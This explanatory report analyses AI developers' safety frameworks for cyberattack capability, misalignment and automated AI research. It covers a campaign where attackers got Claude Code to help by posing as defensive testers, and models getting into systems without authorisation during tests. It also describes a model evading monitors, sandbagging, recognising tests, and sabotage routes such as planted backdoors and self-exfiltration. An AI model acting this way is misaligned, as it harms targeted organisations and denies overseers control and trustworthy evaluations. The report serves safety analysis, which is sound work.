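Developers often run the tests before adding safeguards, to see the model's full ability, again after adding them, and once more close to release, in case late training changed the model.

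No single result shows whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so the Forum recommends assessing several abilities together, such as planning an attack, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, moving through a network and attacking a hardened target without help. It concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient. Its members also agree little on what "hardened" means in practice, although several of their thresholds depend on it.

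The companies share few tests. The Forum's list of benchmarks is incomplete, but the only one on it that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all cite is SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing ordinary software bugs.

The Forum also notes that most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers, and that the frameworks generally have no threshold for how much a model helps highly skilled, well-funded groups. Those groups may gain less from a model, but they can do the most harm.

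### A real campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The attackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company. Claude also made things up, including login details that didn't work, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

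This kind of evidence avoids the main weakness of proxy tasks, since nobody has to argue that the test resembles an attack. It also suggests that models with unimpressive scores could be useful to professionals who supplied their own tools and judgement. In August 2025, a month before Anthropic detected the campaign, OpenAI's best model solved 27% of the company's hacking challenges, according to Parameter's *OpenAI warns new AI models could enable zero-day exploits and complex cyberattacks* (2025). The comparison is loose because the two companies' models differ.

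It is poor evidence of uplift, though, because nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations the same group would have attacked, or broken into, without Claude. The account is also Anthropic's own, and it covers only a campaign that Anthropic caught.

### How the inability claim gave way

The hacking score of OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 76% in three months, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reaching the higher figure in November 2025. On 10 December the company warned that its coming models might be able to produce zero-day exploits against well-protected systems. The table shows later developments.

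| Date | Model | Finding | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI could not rule out that it met the High threshold | High, as a precaution |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Both finished a 32-step simulated attack run by AISI | No threshold at Anthropic; High at OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Found flaws and parts of exploits, but could not carry out a whole attack on hardened targets alone | High |
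| 7 August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Provisional |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Built working chains of zero-day exploits | Critical |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Wrote exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel | Critical |

The AISI simulation is the most useful result from outside the companies because both models faced the same task. They had to take over a simulated corporate network, which AISI expected to take a human expert many hours. Each model succeeded in only a minority of its attempts. That would reassure a defender if failed attempts set an attacker back. They don't in the simulation, which has no defenders, but they might on a real network.

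OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a few months after AISI's result, rates the whole family High, including the cheaper Terra and Luna models. It places Sol, a stronger model than the one AISI tested, below Critical because Sol was unable to complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets in testing. Both results can be true if AISI's undefended network doesn't count as hardened. In that case, AISI's test is evidence about the High level, whose targets are only "reasonably hardened", and provides little evidence about the Critical level. But the remaining inability claim then depends on the word "hardened", which the industry hasn't defined.

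About a month after that claim, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing.

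OpenAI replaced this precautionary statement with a firm designation 25 days later, while Anthropic was still unsure about its biological threshold nine months after its first precautionary classification. Cyber tests can give a clear answer faster because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and testers can try it on real software in their own laboratory. No equivalent safe test exists for a pandemic pathogen.

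### Did Astra meet the wording?

OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence for the designation. First, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than Sol while using far less text, and it also found and exploited two zero-days. Third, security experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

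The results are impressive, but they don't match the Critical wording exactly. The threshold requires exploits of all severity levels in many critical systems without human intervention. The announcement describes expert-led work on one browser and one operating system, and gives no measure of how much the experts steered the model. OpenAI's opening summary of the threshold is also milder than the original. It omits "all severity levels" and, instead of "without human intervention", requires only that no person be "guiding each step", though the full wording appears further down the same page.

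OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of Sol, High. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to find two flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, it later scored 32.1%, against 42.4% for Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The boundary between High and Critical therefore lies somewhere in the ten-point gap between GPT-5.6-Cyber and Astra on this test, but OpenAI hasn't published a score that marks it.

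Still, OpenAI resolved its doubts in favor of caution. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of training on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller-scale work continued, so this fell short of the halt that its framework requires at the Critical level. That rule may not strictly have applied, because OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared that Astra was Critical. Because the company can choose when to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets", it can also choose when its strictest rule takes effect.

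### What OpenAI argues instead

For a Critical model, OpenAI now has to show that its safeguards protect against both attackers using the model and the model launching attacks on its own initiative.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse attackers' requests, screens for misuse with separate classifiers, and reviews past activity for abuse. Accounts that seem risky get stricter refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol.

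That comparison may make Astra look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models designed a similar set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models would naturally do badly on them. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers should catch some that the model misses, but the calculation shows why a refusal rate is not enough to support the safety argument on its own. OpenAI's system card also includes a stricter measure, in which the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series.

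OpenAI requires safeguards on Astra even inside the company because of the second route. Clusters of smaller models check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when a hacking exercise was too hard, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. Sol tried to in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

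OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better, includes less incriminating information, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. So the monitoring is weakest against a model that tries to evade it, and the evidence that Astra isn't inclined to do so comes mostly from tests it might recognise.

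Measuring the full extent of a model's hacking skill creates its own risk, because testers have to reduce the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models in the Hugging Face breach were running with reduced safeguards for this purpose. Testing an inability claim is safe only if the claim is true or the laboratory can contain the model if it is false.

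### Stronger versions for defenders

A safeguard that blocks attackers also blocks professional software testers, because both need to find flaws and prove they are exploitable. OpenAI therefore gives different customers different versions of its models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. Daybreak Blue gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, for everyday defensive work. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber for confirming that exploits work and for more advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* adds that the company trained the Red model to refuse fewer high-risk requests.

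Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's most advanced cyber features, too, would at first be available only to a small group of testers. The public got a model with the same underlying ability but stronger refusals.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected Daybreak Red customers. It completed 95% of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra refused them all, even with Daybreak Blue access, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra's score of zero doesn't measure what it could do if someone got past its refusals, so readers of 2026 cyber scores need to know which version the testers used.

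GPT-6 Cyber lacks most of the refusals that protect the public version, so its safety argument depends on who gets access and what they do with it. OpenAI requires extra identity and account checks, has the model report back more often during high-risk work, and monitors for misuse. It also trained the model to stay within the systems a customer has authorised. In tests without a special prompt, GPT-6 Cyber avoided out-of-scope targets 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. With thousands of security professionals in Daybreak, each possibly running many tasks, a 0.07% failure rate could still mean regular incidents. Vetting people is also imperfect, and Anthropic has admitted that its contractors' vendors could have let an attacker through.

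Outsiders have confirmed much of what OpenAI claims about the model's ability. Mozilla rated all 81 of the new flaws that the model found in its Firefox browser as high severity. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested the model in a mock power plant, where the model found two unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective equipment. OpenAI adjusted its safeguards afterwards. These confirmations are strong because the owners of the software had to check each flaw before fixing it. But they cover only the model's successes and don't show how well the refusals, vetting or monitoring would work against an attacker.

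The Linux results are the best evidence so far that the "many" in OpenAI's threshold has been met. Reuters reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, and that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers with proposed fixes. The earlier Sol model exploited 166 flaws in the same setup. The effort cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 for each exploited flaw, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). An attacker with the $1 billion that Goemans and colleagues assume a state has could afford this hundreds of times over, if it could obtain a comparable model.

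That last condition is central to the dispute about restricted access. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who download open-weight models and strip out the guardrails. OpenAI replies that defenders have a "defender's window", a short period in which they can use the strongest models before similar abilities become widely available. Both sides have a point, because the value of restricting a model depends on how far it is ahead of models that anybody can download. While the lead is large, the restriction keeps an ability away from attackers and gives maintainers time to install fixes, but once the lead is gone, it mainly slows down defenders who follow the rules. A safeguards argument based on restricted access therefore needs regular checks on what open models can do and a deadline for making the argument again.

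## Autonomy and misalignment as a domain

Developers have classified harm that a model causes on its own initiative under autonomy, self-replication, deceptive alignment, sabotage and misalignment. Because the model is the actor, the safety argument has to cover what the model would do as well as what it can do. For example, a company that sells a hacking model only to vetted customers controls which people can attack with it, but it still has to show that the model won't attack anyone on its own.

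Google's rules for accepting risk treat misuse and misalignment differently. In a misuse domain such as cyberattack, Google weighs how well its safeguards work, how widely it releases the model, how often people have tried to misuse such models, and what rival models already offer. For misalignment, it also considers the model's propensities, or how it tends to behave. It can accept a model at its first misalignment threshold if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require. The misuse rules have no such clause, because the bad intent comes from a human attacker. The misalignment rules also don't count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax Google's own. That makes sense, since another company's untrustworthy model doesn't make Google's safer to use.

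Misalignment also differs from other domains in where the harm can occur. Google's misalignment rules cover both releases to outsiders and "high-risk" internal uses, such as letting a model build the company's security infrastructure or automate AI research.

Testing is also harder in this domain, because a model that would misbehave has a reason to behave well when it is being watched. A clean test result could come from either a well-behaved model or a misaligned one that recognises tests. The main safety arguments here are meant to rule out the second possibility.

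### From self-replication to misalignment

The first frameworks focused on whether a model could survive by itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy set its threshold at early signs of self-replication, defined as success on half of a set of test tasks. Google's 2024 framework described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI's "model autonomy" category of December 2023 combined self-replication with automated AI research.

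These thresholds were fairly easy to test, but they left the harm vague. A model that rents a server and copies itself there has escaped its developer, but the threshold does not specify what the model does next. Anthropic decided that a model at its original threshold would not need ASL-3 protections, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024. A model that could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours would get more tests but no extra safeguards. Anthropic dropped the checkpoint in February 2026. OpenAI had by then moved self-replication to its research list.

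In February 2025, Google replaced its autonomy domain with one for deceptive alignment, shifting the focus from a model's ability to survive on its own to its ability to evade oversight. In April 2026, it merged this exploratory domain with machine learning research and set a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it can get around basic oversight (stealth) and find and use details of its own deployment (situational awareness) well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

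Google's periodic risk assessments at that level cover the model's abilities, its alignment and the company's defences. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. This is a light response to a possible loss of human control because it doesn't include a safety case. Google takes this approach because it expects misalignment to cause "significant" harm at this level and "severe" harm only once models can also speed up or automate AI research.

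Anthropic's current threshold, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, concerns irreversible sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The company notes that such sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, since people can usually undo sabotage they notice. It expects the safety argument to change as models improve. While the risk is only plausible, a developer could rely mostly on what its model cannot do. Later it would need some combination of monitoring, limits on access, code review and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

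### An inability argument about scheming

The most developed attempt to show that a model cannot deceive its overseers is the 2025 study of stealth and situational awareness by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google. It deals with scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. The researchers consider both abilities prerequisites for successful scheming. Write H for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth and A for situational awareness:

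H ⇒ S ∧ A

If that is true, a model that lacks either ability cannot cause H.

The researchers built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. The awareness tests check whether a model can find and use facts about its own situation, such as the length limit on its answers or how often somebody checks its work. The stealth tests check whether it can reason about oversight and get around it. None of the frontier models they tested in 2025 showed concerning levels of either ability. They concluded that a model that does not succeed on these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real deployment.

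Part of that margin was gone within months. Google wrote in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model almost always solved three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The tests covered its output limit, the size of its context window (how much text it can take in at once) and how often it is overseen. It did about as well on stealth as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument still holds because a model needs both awareness and stealth to scheme successfully, but it now depends more on the stealth results.

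A model could undermine a test by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. To do this strategically, it must already have enough situational awareness to realise that it is being tested and work out what a bad score will achieve. Frequent testing therefore gives a developer some protection, because the model would have to go from too unaware to fake a result to aware enough to fake it between two rounds of testing. Large jumps in ability between models weaken this protection.

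The other gap is harm without scheming, since an AI system can do damage without a long-term hidden aim. For example, Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face breach had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it. The inability argument covers scheming, so a developer needs a separate argument for a model that breaks rules to finish its task.

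### Anthropic's sabotage argument

Anthropic has published the longest series of arguments in this domain. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was written as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. It rated the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". The analysis centred on Claude Opus 4 and also covered Opus 4.1, but not the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic (2025) was strongly reassured about harms that would need long, reliable work without detection, and less reassured about others.

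By February 2026, when Anthropic published its first full Risk Report, its staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding, research and security, sometimes with no human operator. The report defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. Falsifying safety research results is one example.

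Sabotage does its damage indirectly. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as 50%. If the chance of catastrophe were a hypothetical 2%, sabotage on that scale would raise it to 3% and increase the expected harm by half. On this reasoning, Anthropic ranks sabotage close to the catastrophes it might lead to.

The likelihood of sabotage depends on how people use the model. Anthropic considers sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review everything they produce, and highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Between those cases, the likelihood depends on whether the models have dangerous goals, even occasionally, and on how closely people and monitoring systems watch them.

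#### Eight pathways

Anthropic lists eight ways in which sabotage could happen:

1. The model quietly does poor work across many pieces of safety research.
2. It sabotages particular safety projects.
3. It hides backdoors in code that would help a future misaligned model.
4. It corrupts the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
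7. It sabotages research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. It sabotages decisions in major governments.

Self-replication, which had its own threshold in 2023, now falls mostly under pathway 5. The first four pathways do not require the model to escape. A model could follow them while doing its assigned work, so a test of its ability to earn money and rent servers would miss them.

#### Four claims

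The argument about Opus 4.6 has four main claims before it reaches the safeguards.

| Claim | Evidence | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals were unlikely to begin with | Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers find it to produce a subtly or coherently misaligned model on purpose | Trustworthiness |
| The alignment assessment found no dangerous coherent goals | Tests before release, which found only limited misalignment in particular contexts | Trustworthiness |
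| The model could not undermine that assessment | Its unreliability on complex tasks, tests of sabotage and hidden messages, interpretability work, and exercises with models that researchers had trained to misbehave | Inability |
| The model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to work alone for long | Tests of unwritten reasoning and of long software tasks | Inability |

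The lower half of the table supports the upper half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has dangerous goals, and that its audit would catch such a model 90% of the time and never wrongly flag a safe one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But if the model can hide its goals well enough that the audit would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

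Anthropic also considers whether sandbagging could have distorted the evidence of inability. The argument is somewhat circular because it uses evidence of inability to support the tests of the model's character, but believing that evidence requires some trust in the model's character. Earlier models help reduce this problem because they were too weak to fake much, and a new model that closely resembles them is less likely to hide a very different character. Their record provides less support for a model that differs sharply from them.

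The last part of the argument covers safeguards. Anthropic reviews records of the model's work, checks changes to its code and runs ordinary security monitoring. With these in place, it rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", the same rating it had given in its separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

The argument depended heavily on limits that developers are working to remove. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, but not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that take a human specialist hours. Greater reliability makes the model more useful but also more capable of sabotage.

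### Why the rating rose in August 2026

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examined three abilities that a covert saboteur would need: reasoning without revealing it in written text, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. The June system card for Mythos 5 originally gave the risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June.

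| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low, after the correction |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |

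The August Risk Report describes the situation as of 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models got into outside computer systems without authorisation during tests.

#### The new argument

In August Anthropic replaced the four claims with eight and organised most of them around a calculation. It separates misalignment that the company already knows about from misalignment it doesn't. The unknown kind can be pervasive, which means that it shows up across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only under particular conditions. For each kind, the expected catastrophic harm is

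P(it exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

The table shows which claims fill in the terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
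| Unknown and context-dependent | Chance and harm together are low (claim 4) | Included in the previous column | Low (claim 5) |

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, doesn't have its own cell in the table, but it supports most of the others. If a model can't plan in secret, finding no evidence of secret plans is reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false.

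The invented numbers from the audit example show how much one mistaken belief about a model's abilities could change the estimated risk. Suppose the chance of unknown, pervasive misalignment after a clean audit is 0.5%, and safeguards fail to stop half of the harm. If the model turns out to have strong covert abilities, the chance rises to 4% and the safeguards might miss 90%. The product of the two then grows about fourteenfold, because the mistake affects both numbers. A reader who saw several separate low estimates could easily overestimate the safety they provide together.

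*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the "high" in the first row. It describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents in simulations. Anthropic's claim 2 is that such misbehaviour is concerning but not catastrophic and doesn't reflect a hidden aim.

#### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic said its claims supported a rating of "very low" for misalignment that arises naturally and follows one of the eight pathways, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. For example, after the Hugging Face breach it was less confident that ordinary training would not accidentally produce severe misalignment. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our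 alignment and security efforts* (2026) later described that incident.

Mowshowitz points out another reason. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that an insider plants in a model, is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not be "very low" whatever the other claims established.

The definition of the risk also became narrower. In February it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the August version, according to Mowshowitz, excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Since the rating rose anyway, Anthropic's concern may have increased by more than the one-step change suggests. Mowshowitz objects to the exclusion because much of the damage in OpenAI's breach was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

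#### The disputed steps

Anthropic argues under claim 5 that a model would need several attempts to cause a reversible catastrophe, that many of these would be monitored, and that staff could intervene once one was detected. If monitors had a 30% chance of detecting each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would all go undetected only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But a method that escapes detection once may escape it every time, so the chance that all ten go undetected could stay close to 70%. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour, so a serious attempt would have to look different to stand out.

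The incidents provide some evidence about detection. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found the first three only in a retrospective search, begun after the events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts containing a fourth case from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A search on that scale is good evidence that nothing similar remains hidden in those records. It is weaker support for claim 5, because finding an incident months later only helps if people can still repair the damage.

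Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately and argues that the main candidates, a model escaping or a hidden copy of it inside the company, are likely to be caught and contained before they cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing for a model as capable as Model 2. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, which limits misuse by outsiders, but a model used only inside the company still has access to the systems in most of the eight pathways.

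He also rejects the idea that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and such a model would pass every test. This is a strong objection to the classification, but it shows only that such a model is possible. Anthropic lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

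Another listed limitation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic says a model that recognises a test might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or avoid closer monitoring, or might do badly on a test of deception because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly. A low score on a deception test can therefore come from a model that has good character, has bad character or lacks the skill.

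Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is the completeness premise applied to a single domain. Anthropic supports it by saying that it searched for other pathways and has an answer for each one it found. Mowshowitz replies that solving eight problems is little evidence that the defences would handle an unforeseen ninth, because the company designed them with those eight in mind. The evidence would be stronger if someone else proposed new pathways after Anthropic had finalised its safeguards.

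### Outside reviews

Anthropic published an internal review and one by METR alongside the 2025 pilot. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has had the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The trust had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. A review on these terms can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the report, but it can't establish whether that evidence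 is complete.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had much better access for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from that review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. A misalignment review with the same access could check the claims that matter most here, such as how the models behaved in training and how often monitors caught misbehaviour that testers had planted.

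## AI research automation as a domain

Developers treat automated AI research as a risk domain because, although it does no damage by itself, it would bring the dangers in every other domain sooner. Google calls it a cross-cutting risk factor, and Anthropic worries that faster research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that this might also make people more likely to lose control of AI.

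Faster AI research can weaken safety arguments in other domains even if the test results behind them are correct. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected gains after release. If AI doubled the pace of those gains, the margin would last six months, but a vaccine factory would take as long to build as before.

The usual safeguards argument doesn't fit AI research automation either. In biology, a developer tries to block a model's dangerous uses and keep the harmless ones, but here the worrying use is the one the developer wants. Once a model can do the research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make three arguments, none of which limits the pace of research: that outsiders can't misuse or steal the model, that the developer's own staff can't misuse it, and that the model has no dangerous goals of its own, such as sabotaging the research.

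### How the companies define the line

| Level | What it takes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Its present staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI does the research | The pace without much help from AI |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gets the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
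| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | The pace of 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Its present teams |

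An AI that doubled the pace of a company's progress would be past Anthropic's threshold and probably past Google's first level. Under OpenAI's framework, it would be past High but well short of Critical, which requires either a fivefold speed-up or a model that is a superhuman researcher.

OpenAI's Critical ratings for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber cover cybersecurity and don't imply that either model can automate research. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028. If that system were better than human researchers, it would meet the Critical definition for this domain. OpenAI is therefore working toward something close to an ability that its framework treats as a reason to stop.

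### Why double the pace means 81-fold

In Anthropic's example of what "double the rate of progress" means, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the company fits two such years into one. Each year multiplies the result of the last, so the scale-up is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. More generally, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale by g, a year at k times the normal rate multiplies it by gᵏ.

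Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up AI progress by much less than a factor of two. Suppose that computing power still triples each year, because AI research assistants don't produce more chips. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold scale-up in a year instead of the normal 9-fold, so algorithms would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. If researchers who worked twice as fast raised the yearly gain in efficiency only from 3-fold to 5-fold (an invented figure), the total scale-up would be 15-fold, and the rate of progress would be ln 15 ÷ ln 9, or about 1.2 times normal.

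### The rewrites of April and July 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic set the threshold at compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In April it clarified that this meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI.

The new baseline caused a different problem, because it could be met without any acceleration. If computing power became scarce, progress without AI might fall to half its old pace, and AI tools might only restore that pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which satisfies the comparison in Anthropic's April wording. In July Anthropic added a comparison with the fastest pace it had kept up over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It also now requires that continuing the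 trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, where the April text said only that it "could".

Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and AI that only offsets a slowdown hasn't started that process. This reasoning is coherent, and the change lets reviewers check a record of past models, which they can't do for an imaginary world without AI tools. The drawback is that the threshold would remain uncrossed in the scarcity example, even though AI accounts for half of the company's progress and people might already struggle to oversee its work.

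The July text is ambiguous about how the expected pace of progress is defined. It requires progress to be double the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, and separately requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. If the expected pace already allows for extra staff and computing power, AI must account for all of the doubling, and the second requirement is redundant. The second requirement makes sense only if the expected pace is something like an older forecast.

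### February's evidence that the line was uncrossed

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the models had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to show what they still couldn't do. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 was likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

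The survey works like an easy proxy task, because a model that can't do a junior researcher's job can't replace the whole research staff. But METR (2026) reviewed that section and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

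The miscount makes little statistical difference. If the other 15 all answered "no" and were a random sample of staff, as many as 18% of their colleagues could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. Counting the missing answer as a "no" lowers that to 17%. The bigger problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the answers are opinions about what a model might do in three months.

METR's most important objection was that the argument covered only full automation. A model can greatly speed up research before it replaces any researchers, and that speedup alone can meet Anthropic's threshold.

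METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, led it to accept that the risk was very low. It also noted that nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about AI research, because most of that research happens inside companies that don't publish it. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and measures that would show acceleration earlier.

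### Measuring the speed-up

Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that AL4 work made up 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

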